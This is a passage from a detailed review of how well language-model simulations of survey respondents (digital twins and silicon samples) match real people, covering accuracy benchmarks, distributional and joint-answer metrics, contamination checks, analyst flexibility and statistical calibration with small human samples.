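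The 2026 revision provides real data for the same calculation. The first column below gives the accuracy that Park and colleagues report on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, and the other two are calculated from it. The last column shows how far each method gets from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer towards the person's own consistency.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised | Share of the gap closed |
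|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The richer twins contain information about the people they simulate, and those with both the interview and the survey answers close two-thirds of the gap. The demographic twins show how misleading the normalised score can be, since they score 0.76 but beat the stranger's guess by only one point.

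The 88% result holds up less well. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so an answer one step away on a five-point scale counted as 0.75, and random guessing reached 59%. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, rescored those twins and compared them with a predictor that gave each participant the average answer of the others. This predictor reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. It also beat the simulated respondents in three other datasets, including the GPT-3 answers from Argyle and colleagues' original silicon-sampling study.

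A twin can answer a question that nobody has ever been asked, whereas the average answer is known only after someone surveys real people. A twin that lands near the average on a new question is therefore useful. But its answer gives the ministry information about parents in general, and a model may be able to provide that without a twin. According to Ahn and colleagues, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found in *Synthetic Personalities* that a model with no persona gets many answers right because it predicts the most common one.

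### What is distinctive about a person

To separate knowledge of a person from knowledge of people, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts. In simplified form, the answer $z_{pi}$ of person $p$ to question $i$ is

$$z_{pi}=m_i+a_p+b_{pi}+e_{pi}$$

$m_i$ is everyone's average answer to the question, and $a_p$ is the person's tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions. The term $b_{pi}$ is her lasting reaction to this particular question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that varies between occasions. In an invented example, parents on average support the child benefit plan at 55 out of 100, and the mother in Leeds gives it 80. Perhaps 5 of the extra points come from her general tendency to agree, 15 from having a toddler, and 5 from her mood that day.

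Because Toubia and colleagues had asked the same people the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate the size of each part. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation around the average answers, general answering habits 6.4%, and lasting reactions to particular questions 54.8%. The twins recovered about a tenth of those lasting reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Most of what the twins missed was stable, so their poor performance can't be blamed on people giving inconsistent answers.

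### The test with 19 new studies

In the largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), including Toubia, compared 1,784 participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset with their digital twins. The comparison covered 164 outcomes across 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to political donations. Most of the material was new, which matters because a model's training data may include accounts of famous experiments. The twins showed a strong "default effect", the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it.

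The researchers also varied how much the prompt contained about the person:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to its person's, while the correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

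The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, though they improved how well the twins ranked people. A correlation of 0.2 is still weak. If answers followed a bell curve and the ministry used the twins to sort parents into a more favourable and a less favourable half, it would place about 56% of them correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The twins were not much better at estimating a group's average answer, where their error was about what one would expect from asking only ten people.

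Peng and colleagues also found that twins given full records answered more like the model with no persona than like the people they simulated. Park and colleagues report the opposite in their 2026 revision. Their twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person they simulated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Park and colleagues used a newer model, Opus 5.5, which Peng and colleagues had not tried, though they had found no gain from several other alternatives to their own model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The difference in questions probably matters more. A twin that predicts a missing General Social Survey answer has seen most of the person's other answers, which are closely related, whereas a study of hiring algorithms may have no connection to anything in the record. Park and two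 of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though the original study predates the company.

### More data, and better use of it

Giving the twins in the 19 studies more information about each person improved their predictions only a little. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation around the average answers the twins could explain. It was 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. When they swapped the predictions among participants, so that each was compared with the wrong person's answers, the figure fell to nearly zero. The record therefore did supply some real information about the individual.

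A longer interview may not improve accuracy much either. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the person's way of speaking contributed little. But simulations based on a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves were no more accurate than those based on demographics.

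Part of the difficulty is how the model uses the record. Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that learns how much weight to give each earlier answer. On Toubia and colleagues' questions, the regression accounted for 15.35% of the variation and the twins for 5.28%. In the 19 studies, the figures were 9.00% and 4.44%. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, but its results still show that the records held a good deal of information that the twins did not use.

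*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison question by question in a study of retirement attitudes. The researchers used a large European survey of ageing to build twins of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, each from about 175 answers. The prompt listed the questions and answers and asked the model to predict how "this same person" would answer another. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on other respondents' answers to the target question. Higher is better throughout the table. The first two rows are correlations, and the others are F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how well the predicted categories match the actual ones.

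| Question | Random forest | Demographic twin | Twin with about 175 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Most important period when planning savings | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Sum in compound interest | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

On ten further questions about health, work and well-being, the random forest did best on eight. The richer twins did better than the demographic ones on almost every question, and they matched the overall spread of answers more closely than the forest did on about half of the 15 questions. A stronger model might have improved the twins' results, but the survey's privacy rules barred commercial cloud models, so Garzón and colleagues had to use a small one that ran on their own machines.

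Even with Opus 5.5, twins predict only about as well as ordinary statistics. Park and colleagues' best twins reached 72.8%, and decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6%. The twins' real advantage is that they needed no such answers. A ministry that has already put its question to a thousand parents can predict other parents' answers more cheaply with a regression. Twins would be worth their cost on questions that nobody has answered yet, the situation Peng and colleagues tested.

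Training the model on human answers has given mixed results. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers to the target questions, accuracy rose to 75.2%. But Ahn and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse at telling people apart in the 19 new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which on its own would suggest that the twins had become more lifelike, but its recovery of people's lasting reactions to particular questions fell by more than half.

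### Which questions suit a twin?

Twins do best when the record contains information directly relevant to the question. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the twins recovered about a quarter of people's lasting reactions on ten questions about support for public policies, but less than 1% on the other 29 questions compared. The records included party and ideology, which strongly predict a person's view of deportation but barely predict how she judges a gamble. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel's answers from before 2023 to predict later ones and found a compatible result. Their simulations worked best on questions where people differ little and for respondents with common patterns of answers, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

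However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, and also on questions where one answer makes a person look good. Their political studies went beyond familiar policy questions. One measured what people thought of donors who give to both parties, which is hard to predict from a party label.

Even the best twins are weak at predicting choices with consequences. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where participants could win money, twins built from interviews or survey answers did no better than those built from demographics, and none predicted a person's choice better than the sample average did. The twins chose the most profitable option more often than the participants did. In the Twin-2K-500 data, about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of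 their twins refused it. A long record of someone's opinions evidently isn't enough for a model to predict when that person will turn down the option with the better odds or payoff.

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park and colleagues' study, basing simulations on both interviews and survey answers narrowed differences in accuracy between groups until they were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups themselves answered.

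On this evidence, the ministry could learn a little about whether the mother in Leeds supports the child benefit plan by asking her twin, because her party, her income and her children's ages are all relevant. If it asked whether she would stop paying for the twelve-year-old's school bus, and her record contained nothing related to that, the answer would mostly be a prediction about mothers like her.

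## How can the gap between a simulated and a real population be detected?

Researchers can check a digital twin against the person it simulates, but most simulated respondents have no real counterpart. If the ministry simulates 1,000 parents and surveys 1,000 real ones, it has to compare the two groups as wholes. The checks range from reading a few answers to see whether they sound right to comparing complete sets of answers, and a simulation can pass one check and badly fail the next.

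### Plausible answers and accurate averages

The weakest check is whether a real parent might have given the simulated answers. Language models are very good at producing such answers, so most simulations will pass. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) argues that personas are so easy to use that their errors become hard to spot. A reader may notice a simulated parent who forgets how many children she has, but cannot tell by reading 1,000 plausible answers whether 400 or 600 of them should support the plan.

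For that, the ministry needs a benchmark survey. The usual summary of the differences is the mean absolute error, which averages the gaps with their signs ignored, as Pew did for its twins. If $s_i$ is a simulated figure, such as the percentage saying yes to question $i$, and $h_i$ is the real one, then over $n$ figures

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i-h_i|$$

A small error may only mean that the answers were easy to predict. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with answers from a 2010 South Korean shopping survey about instant noodles. Four models predicted a purchase under each of 12 promotions, but their purchase rates were off by only 4.8 points on average because about 95% of the real participants had also said they would buy.

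Averages also leave out disagreement. If half of parents rate the plan 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A simulation in which every parent answers 3 would show no error if only the averages were compared.

### The distribution of answers

The ministry can detect this by comparing the marginal distributions of the simulated and real respondents, meaning the share of each group that gives each answer to a question. One measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It equals the smallest proportion of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the distributions to match. On Pew's question about whether Trump keeps his promises, the distance is about 0.49, so nearly half of the twins would have to answer differently.

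On a rating scale it also matters how far the answers would have to move, and the Wasserstein distance measures this. For a scale from 1 to $K$,

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|S_k-H_k|$$

where $S_k$ and $H_k$ are the proportions of simulated and real respondents who answer $k$ or lower. Here are three simulations of the parents who split evenly between 1 and 5:

| Simulated answers | Error in the average | Total variation | Wasserstein |
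|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Half answer 2, half answer 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half answer 1, half answer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second simulation at least shows a divided public, and only the Wasserstein distance gives it credit for that.

Even a perfect simulation would rarely match a human sample exactly, because two samples of real people also differ by chance. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, estimated the size of this chance difference by randomly splitting 85 participants into two halves 2,000 times. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, the distance between the halves was about 0.05, with scores rescaled to a common range. The distance between the simulated samples and the human answers averaged 0.19, too large to be explained by chance.

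### Differences within groups

A simulation can match the national distribution while getting the distribution in every group wrong. For example, if 60% of mothers and 40% of fathers support a plan, a simulation that swaps these figures will still produce the correct total of 50% when the two groups are equal in size. Repeating the checks for each group, including the check on how much its members disagree, can reveal such errors.

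Chen and colleagues measured how much simulated answers exaggerate differences between groups by calculating the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them. In the General Social Survey, people's political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, the figure was as high as 67%, so politics predicted those answers far better than it predicts real ones. When the researchers asked for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice, the overall distributions came close to the human ones on this survey, but the exaggeration remained, so comparing only the overall distributions would have missed it.

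The exaggeration would also mislead someone using the simulation to make a decision. Chen and colleagues worked out which group a team would target if it wanted the people with the strongest views on a question. Depending on the model and survey, the simulated answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

Making the output more random can produce the right spread of answers without giving any simulated parent a settled view. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that noisier answers did not fix the lack of variety within US parties, but that giving personas in the same party stable differences helped. The paper recommends publishing test-retest reliability, a measure of how consistently a respondent answers the same question twice, alongside any measure of spread.

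A simulation can be too consistent, though. Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The two ratings correlated at about 0.32 when the questions were asked in one order and 0.67 in the other. A simulation whose answers didn't depend on the order would be more consistent than real people, so it couldn't be used to find out whether a questionnaire has order effects.

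### Combinations of views

Suppose the ministry asks 100 real parents two questions: whether to pay more for children under five, and whether to pay less for children over eleven. Half say yes to both and half say no to both. A simulator gets each question right, at 50% yes, but draws the two answers independently:

| More for under-fives? | Less for over-elevens? | Real parents | Simulated parents |
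|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 25 |
| No | No | 50 | 25 |

Both simulated marginal distributions match the real ones exactly, but half of the simulated parents hold a pair of views that no real parent holds. Officials might conclude that a quarter of parents want the increase without the cut, and look for other money to fund it. The total variation distance is 0 for each question but 0.5 for the joint distribution, which shows how each person's answers combine.

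Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, note that most earlier studies put each question to the model separately. Nothing then connects a simulated person's answers to each other except the persona.

The opposite error is to connect answers too tightly. Kutzner and colleagues describe work by Choi and colleagues in which belief in a piece of misinformation correlated almost perfectly with willingness to share it among simulated respondents, but only moderately among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly found that synthetic answers resembled the output of a consistent rule applied to a few facts in the persona. Kutzner and colleagues count relationships cleaner than those in human data as a failure.

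A researcher can test for both errors by comparing the correlations between questions in the two populations, as Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. For the ministry's two questions, the correlation is 1 among the real parents and 0 among the simulated ones, so the error is obvious. The result depends on how the researcher calculates the correlations. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that the score used by Williams and colleagues is calculated from each group's average answers. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members therefore doesn't change the score. It measures whether opinions vary together from group to group and can't be used to detect invented individuals. When Kumagae and Kaneko built artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently within groups, the score was 0.994, compared with 0.995 for two halves of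 the real sample.

A simulation can reproduce the correlations between individual answers and still produce unrealistic people. Suppose every real parent answers yes to either one or all three of three yes-or-no questions, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Each question gets 50% yes, and no two questions are correlated. A simulation that draws each answer independently with a 50% chance of yes matches these figures, but half of its simulated parents answer yes to two questions or none, which no real parent does.

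### The respondent coverage gap

In October 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko proposed detecting such errors by comparing each person's full set of 100 answers. They measure the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. On a rating scale, the difference is a fraction of the scale's length. On a question with unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

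The next step is to find each real person's nearest simulated neighbour and take the distance $d_{H\to G}$ within which 95% of real people have one. The same calculation between real people, leaving out each person's match with herself, gives $d_{H\to H}$. The respondent coverage gap is the ratio

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d_{H\to G}}{d_{H\to H}}$$

If 95% of real parents have another real parent within a distance of 0.20, but 95% have a simulated parent only within 0.25, the ratio of the second distance to the first is 1.25. If a second sample of real parents of equal size replaced the simulated one, the ratio should be about 1.

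A companion measure, the off-support ratio, starts from the simulated people and looks for their nearest real neighbours:

$$\text{OSR}=\frac{d_{G\to H}}{d_{H\to H}}$$

Measuring distances in the two directions reveals different faults. In the ministry's two-question survey, every real parent has an exact match among the simulated ones, so only distances measured from the simulated parents to the real ones would reveal the 50 invented parents. A coverage gap above 1 with an off-support ratio below 1 indicates that the simulated people cluster around some real people and leave others without a close match, a pattern Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

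They tested six models on US respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. The personas described several hundred groups, each defined by up to eight traits. For every group, a model produced 100 respondents, answering one question at a time with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. Some of the results are below:

| | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
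|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws from human answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All six models had gaps of about 1.20 to 1.28 on the values survey. They did worse than drawing each answer independently from the human marginal distributions, the crude method used to invent half of the ministry's parents. The Gaussian copula, a statistical method that also imitates the correlations between pairs of questions, came closest to a real sample.

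The comparison favours the copula and the independent draws, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both to the same human data they used for scoring. Those results therefore indicate what someone with access to the answers could achieve. When they refitted both methods to other members of the larger groups, the copula scored 1.09 on the values survey and the independent draws 1.17, still better than the models' 1.19 to 1.26. On the election survey, Llama 3.3 tied with the independent draws.

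Wrong marginal distributions explain part of the gap. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the human distribution on every question, the models' scores on the values survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. Simulating more people also narrowed the gap, but with 10,000 per group, the three models tested at that size still scored 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00.

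Two better models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly outperformed independent draws on the election survey, but their simulated respondents were even more concentrated around typical people. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt improved every model's score, but none matched the copula. The study covered only US respondents and short demographic personas, so it did not test how twins built from long interviews would score.

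The coverage gap can also miss errors because it doesn't depend directly on how many people hold each set of views. Suppose 90 simulated parents said yes to both of the ministry's questions and ten said no to both. Every real parent would have an exact match and no simulated parent would hold an unknown combination, yet support would be 40 points too high. The ministry would still need to compare the ordinary percentages.

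### What would a simple method have scored?

Silicon samples, like digital twins, should be tested against a simple predictor. Chen and colleagues used half of the real respondents to build a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the other half of the US sample, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the same as the best language model, while a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%.

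Comparing a simulation with a simple baseline can also show what the simulation is useful for. In the noodle survey, Moon and colleagues pooled the human answers from all 12 promotions and used the result as the prediction for each one. For the brands' shares, this baseline was off by 18 points on average, while the best model was off by 5.5. For the number of packets people would buy, the baseline did better, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.64 compared with 1.47 for the best model. A noodle company could reasonably use a model to guess which brand a promotion would favour, but not to decide how much to stock.

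The noodle survey also shows why a test should include several models. The model that best predicted brand shares also tended to predict more purchases under promotions where fewer people said they would buy. Someone who tested only that model on only one of these questions could have formed a very good or a very bad opinion of simulation, depending on the question.

### Has the model already seen the answers?

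Asking a model directly whether it has already learned a survey's published results doesn't establish whether it has. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation* (2026) tried this with a contamination probe that named the survey and the question and offered "unknown" as an answer. The models declined to give figures in all 180 attempts. When the researchers removed the "unknown" option and insisted on a best recollection, the two models that complied were off by about 7 points, slightly less than with a neutral prompt. The paper concludes only that the probe produced no exact tables, since the models could still have learned the results approximately.

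Some researchers compare how well a model matches surveys from before and after its knowledge cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) sets out such a test using yearly surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. If a model matches the earlier years much better than the later ones, memory is a likely reason. But surveys that repeat their questions every year often get similar answers, so a model could do well on a new survey because it learned an earlier one.

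Unpublished data are safer, which is why Moon and colleagues used a survey that had stayed private since 2010. New questions are better still, especially if researchers record their predictions before anyone has answered. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this for questions that did not exist when the model was trained. The simulations had some success at ranking the questions. When they ranked them by how much people's answers would vary, the correlation with the human ranking was between 0.31 and 0.44, depending on the method. But the simulated answers were distributed differently from the human ones on 20 of 22 questions.

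Researchers can check for memorised results more easily by changing a few words in a well-known item so that it means something else. People's answers should change, while a model relying on the familiar version may repeat the old answer. Cummins describes a 2025 study in which Schröder and colleagues did this with moral dilemmas. Human participants adjusted their judgements to the new meaning, but the models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. This suggests that the models were responding to the familiar wording, though it can't show whether they had memorised particular answers.

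### How much depends on the analyst

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt format, which facts to include and how random the output should be. Cummins tested how much these choices matter by simulating the same 85 participants in 252 defensible ways. The participants had rated their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans and completed the questionnaire about a just world. The correlation between the two measures was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

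Small changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, were enough to reverse the finding. GPT-3.5 came closest to the human result at a temperature of 1, with a correlation of 0.24. At 1.5 the correlation was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was zero. Cummins also found no set-up that was good at everything. Those that ranked participants more accurately on belief in a just world tended to estimate the correlation less accurately.

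The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 participants. When Cummins split the participants into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulated correlation differed from a human one. On this measure, the typical simulation did about as well as a small second sample of people. But there were so many simulation set-ups that at least one did better than the human sample in 99.7% of the splits. An analyst who tried them all and reported the best could almost always claim that simulation was better than asking people.

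Cummins then revisited a study from Argyle and colleagues' original silicon-sampling paper. The study had compared how strongly 11 survey items were related to each other in human and simulated data. Cummins tried 66 set-ups on 500 of the respondents, and 53 of the set-ups produced enough answers to analyse. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of relationships ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 sample was 0.72. The same method could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on set-up choices that readers might not be told about.

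Cummins recommends that researchers write down the purpose, the benchmark and the measure of success in advance, and report the results for all reasonable set-ups. Researchers who want to pick the best set-up should choose it on one part of the human data and test it on another. When Cummins tried this with the 85 participants, the winning set-up missed the correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. With the 500 respondents, the winning set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A set-up can therefore score very well by chance on a small benchmark, and a second sample is needed to detect this.

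### What does a passed test allow?

Kutzner and colleagues have proposed a set of levels so that researchers can state exactly what they have checked. Four of the seven authors are affiliated with Artificial Societies, a London company that runs a joint research programme on validating synthetic populations.

| Level | What should match human data |
|---|---|
| L0, location | Averages and percentages |
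| L1, dispersion | The spread of answers |
| L2, response process | Consistency, and reactions to wording and order |
| L3, structure | Relationships between answers |
| E, experimental | The effect of a change, such as a new message |
| C, behaviour | What people actually do |

Kutzner and colleagues set different requirements for different uses. A simulation used to explore ideas or pilot a questionnaire must pass levels L0 to L2. One that replaces a human sample in a comparison between groups must also pass L3 and E, and needs some human data to correct it. One that forecasts responses to a policy must predict behaviour, because people often don't do what they say in surveys they will do. A simulation must meet the requirements for its use separately for each relevant group.

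The requirement may be too strict for exploratory work. The simulations of new questions almost always failed to match the human distributions, but they gave some useful information about which questions would behave differently from others. A ministry choosing which of 40 draft questions to try out on real parents could use that information to rank them without trusting any of the simulated percentages. The demand for behavioural evidence is easier to defend for forecasting, but Kutzner and colleagues know of no validation of synthetic samples against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

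### Results that don't carry over

A simulation that passes on one question may fail on another. One of Cummins's set-ups, GPT-3.5 with full demographics and a temperature of 1.5, ranked first in the reanalysis of Argyle and colleagues' data, but nearly three-quarters of the set-ups outperformed it in the study of 85 participants. Chen and colleagues tested the same models and prompts on two surveys. The best models tied with the lookup table on one survey and fell far behind it on the other.

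Test results also go out of date as models and public opinion change, so a test from March may not apply in October even if the prompt is the same. A ministry that relied on simulated parents would have to keep surveying real ones to know whether the simulation was still accurate.

For small groups, even a new survey may not help much. If it includes 30 single fathers and half of them support the plan, the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points, so simulations showing 35% and 65% support would both be consistent with the survey.

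Some groups have no trustworthy benchmark, such as parents who are entitled to a benefit but have never heard of it or can't manage the application. Surveys may get few responses from them. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that instructions don't easily get models trained to be helpful to imitate such difficulties, which would lead a simulation to overestimate how many of these parents will claim. Accurate results for parents in general wouldn't reveal that error.

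## Can a small human sample correct a simulation's errors?

A ministry that has surveyed real parents to test its simulation can also use their answers to estimate and correct the simulation's error. If the simulation overstates support by 11 points among the parents surveyed, the ministry can subtract 11 points from its result for parents in general. This method is called statistical calibration. The number of interviews it saves depends on how well the model predicts which individuals will support the plan, and models are poor at that.

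### Past agreement gives no guarantee

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts calibration with a more common practice, which it calls heuristic validation. Researchers show that simulated answers match human ones on some questions, then rely on the simulation alone for related questions that no one has asked people. In one example, researchers found that models played trust games much as people do and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly.

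When a person passes one test of a concept, we can usually infer that they would pass others. Someone who can explain what a metaphor is, for example, can normally recognise one in a poem. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that any person who understood the concept would find easy.

The paper draws on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out the conditions for safely replacing human answers with simulated ones. The model must not have seen the questions during training, which is hard to check because the developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data. The model's errors must also not distort the specific quantity being estimated, and a low average error doesn't ensure this. If a simulation overstates support by four points among parents of young children and understates it by four among parents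 of older ones, the errors can cancel in the total, but the estimated gap between the two groups will be off by eight points.

Errors of this kind can be large even when most predictions are correct. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, predicted labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors for a new question, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

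The one sound way to generalise from past agreement is to choose the test questions at random. A ministry with a bank of 400 draft questions could put 40 randomly chosen ones to real parents. The average error on those 40 would be a fair estimate of the average error on all 400, even if the model had memorised some of the answers. But that average would not show whether the simulation was two or twenty points off on the question about older children.

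### The corrected estimate

Calibration doesn't require the model to be accurate. Most of the research on correcting simulated surveys uses prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The ministry surveys $n$ real parents and also simulates each of them, then simulates a much larger number $N$ of other parents. If $y$ is a real answer and $\hat{y}$ a simulated one, with 1 for support and 0 for anything else, the estimate of support is

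$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)$$

The first term is the average simulated answer, and the second is the average difference between the human and simulated answers for people who have both.

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated parents support the plan. For a sample of 400 real parents, the simulation predicts 58% support, but 47% support it. The correction is 47 − 58 = −11 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

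Writing the same sum as 47 + (60 − 58) shows why the method works. If the 400 and the 10,000 are both random samples of parents, the model's average predictions for the two groups should differ only by chance. Any general bias in the model affects the 60 and the 58 equally, so it cancels out. A model that was 20 points more favourable about everyone would give 80% and 78%, and the corrected estimate would still be 49%. The simulation contributes only the two-point adjustment, which suggests that the 400 happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of parent who support the plan.

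### How many people are the simulated answers worth?

The benefit of adding simulated answers is a smaller standard error, meaning less random uncertainty in the estimate. For separate samples,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(y-\hat{y})}{n}$$

The 400 real parents alone give a standard error of 2.5 points. Suppose the simulation and the parent disagree in 25% of cases. The variance of the difference is then 0.25 − 0.11², or about 0.238, and the standard error is

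$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.238}{400}}\approx 0.025$$

That is again 2.5 points, so the simulated answers have added no precision. If the simulated and human answers disagree in only 15% of cases, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. A survey without simulation would need about 675 people to be that precise, a figure called the effective sample size. Even an unlimited number of simulations would raise it only to about 720, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the error with just 400 people.

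The ministry can do better by giving the simulation less weight. It multiplies the two-point adjustment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the standard error as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda=47+\lambda(60-58)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the ministry ignores the simulation, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses the original formula. In the example, the results are:

| | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error, points | Effective sample size |
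|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 0 | 47% | 2.5 | 400 |
| 25% disagreement, full weight | 1 | 49% | 2.5 | about 400 |
| 25% disagreement, best weight | 0.5 | 48% | 2.2 | about 540 |
| 15% disagreement, full weight | 1 | 49% | 1.9 | about 675 |
| 15% disagreement, best weight | 0.7 | 48.4% | 1.8 | about 800 |

With the best weight, the gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and human answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the largest possible reduction in the variance, which is the square of the standard error, as

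$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

A ministry can therefore drop a given share of its human sample only if $\rho^2$ is larger than that share, however many people it simulates. It needs a correlation above 0.32 to drop a tenth of the sample, above 0.5 to drop a quarter, and above 0.71 to drop half.

The worked example's correlations of 0.52 and 0.72 are optimistic. The correlation was only about 0.2 for the twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies. At that level, adding 10,000 simulated answers to a sample of 400 people would be as informative as surveying about 415 people.

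Better models could raise the correlation, but the inconsistency of people's own answers limits how far. If noise makes up 38.8% of the variation, as Ahn and colleagues estimated for the Twin-2K-500 data, a model with complete information about each person's stable characteristics would have a $\rho^2$ of only about 0.61. On questions like those, even such a model could replace at most about three-fifths of a human sample.

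### Gains in real studies

Researchers have measured only small gains. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating a model's predictions as extra observations that may be informative, with human answers as the gold standard. Its test used 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas and 100,000 predicted ones. Hullman and colleagues report that the predictions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%.

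Even a gain of this size can justify its cost in a large study. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human answer and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, the extra precision in the moral dilemmas study would cost about $1,100 to get from predictions and about $6,400 to get from more human answers.

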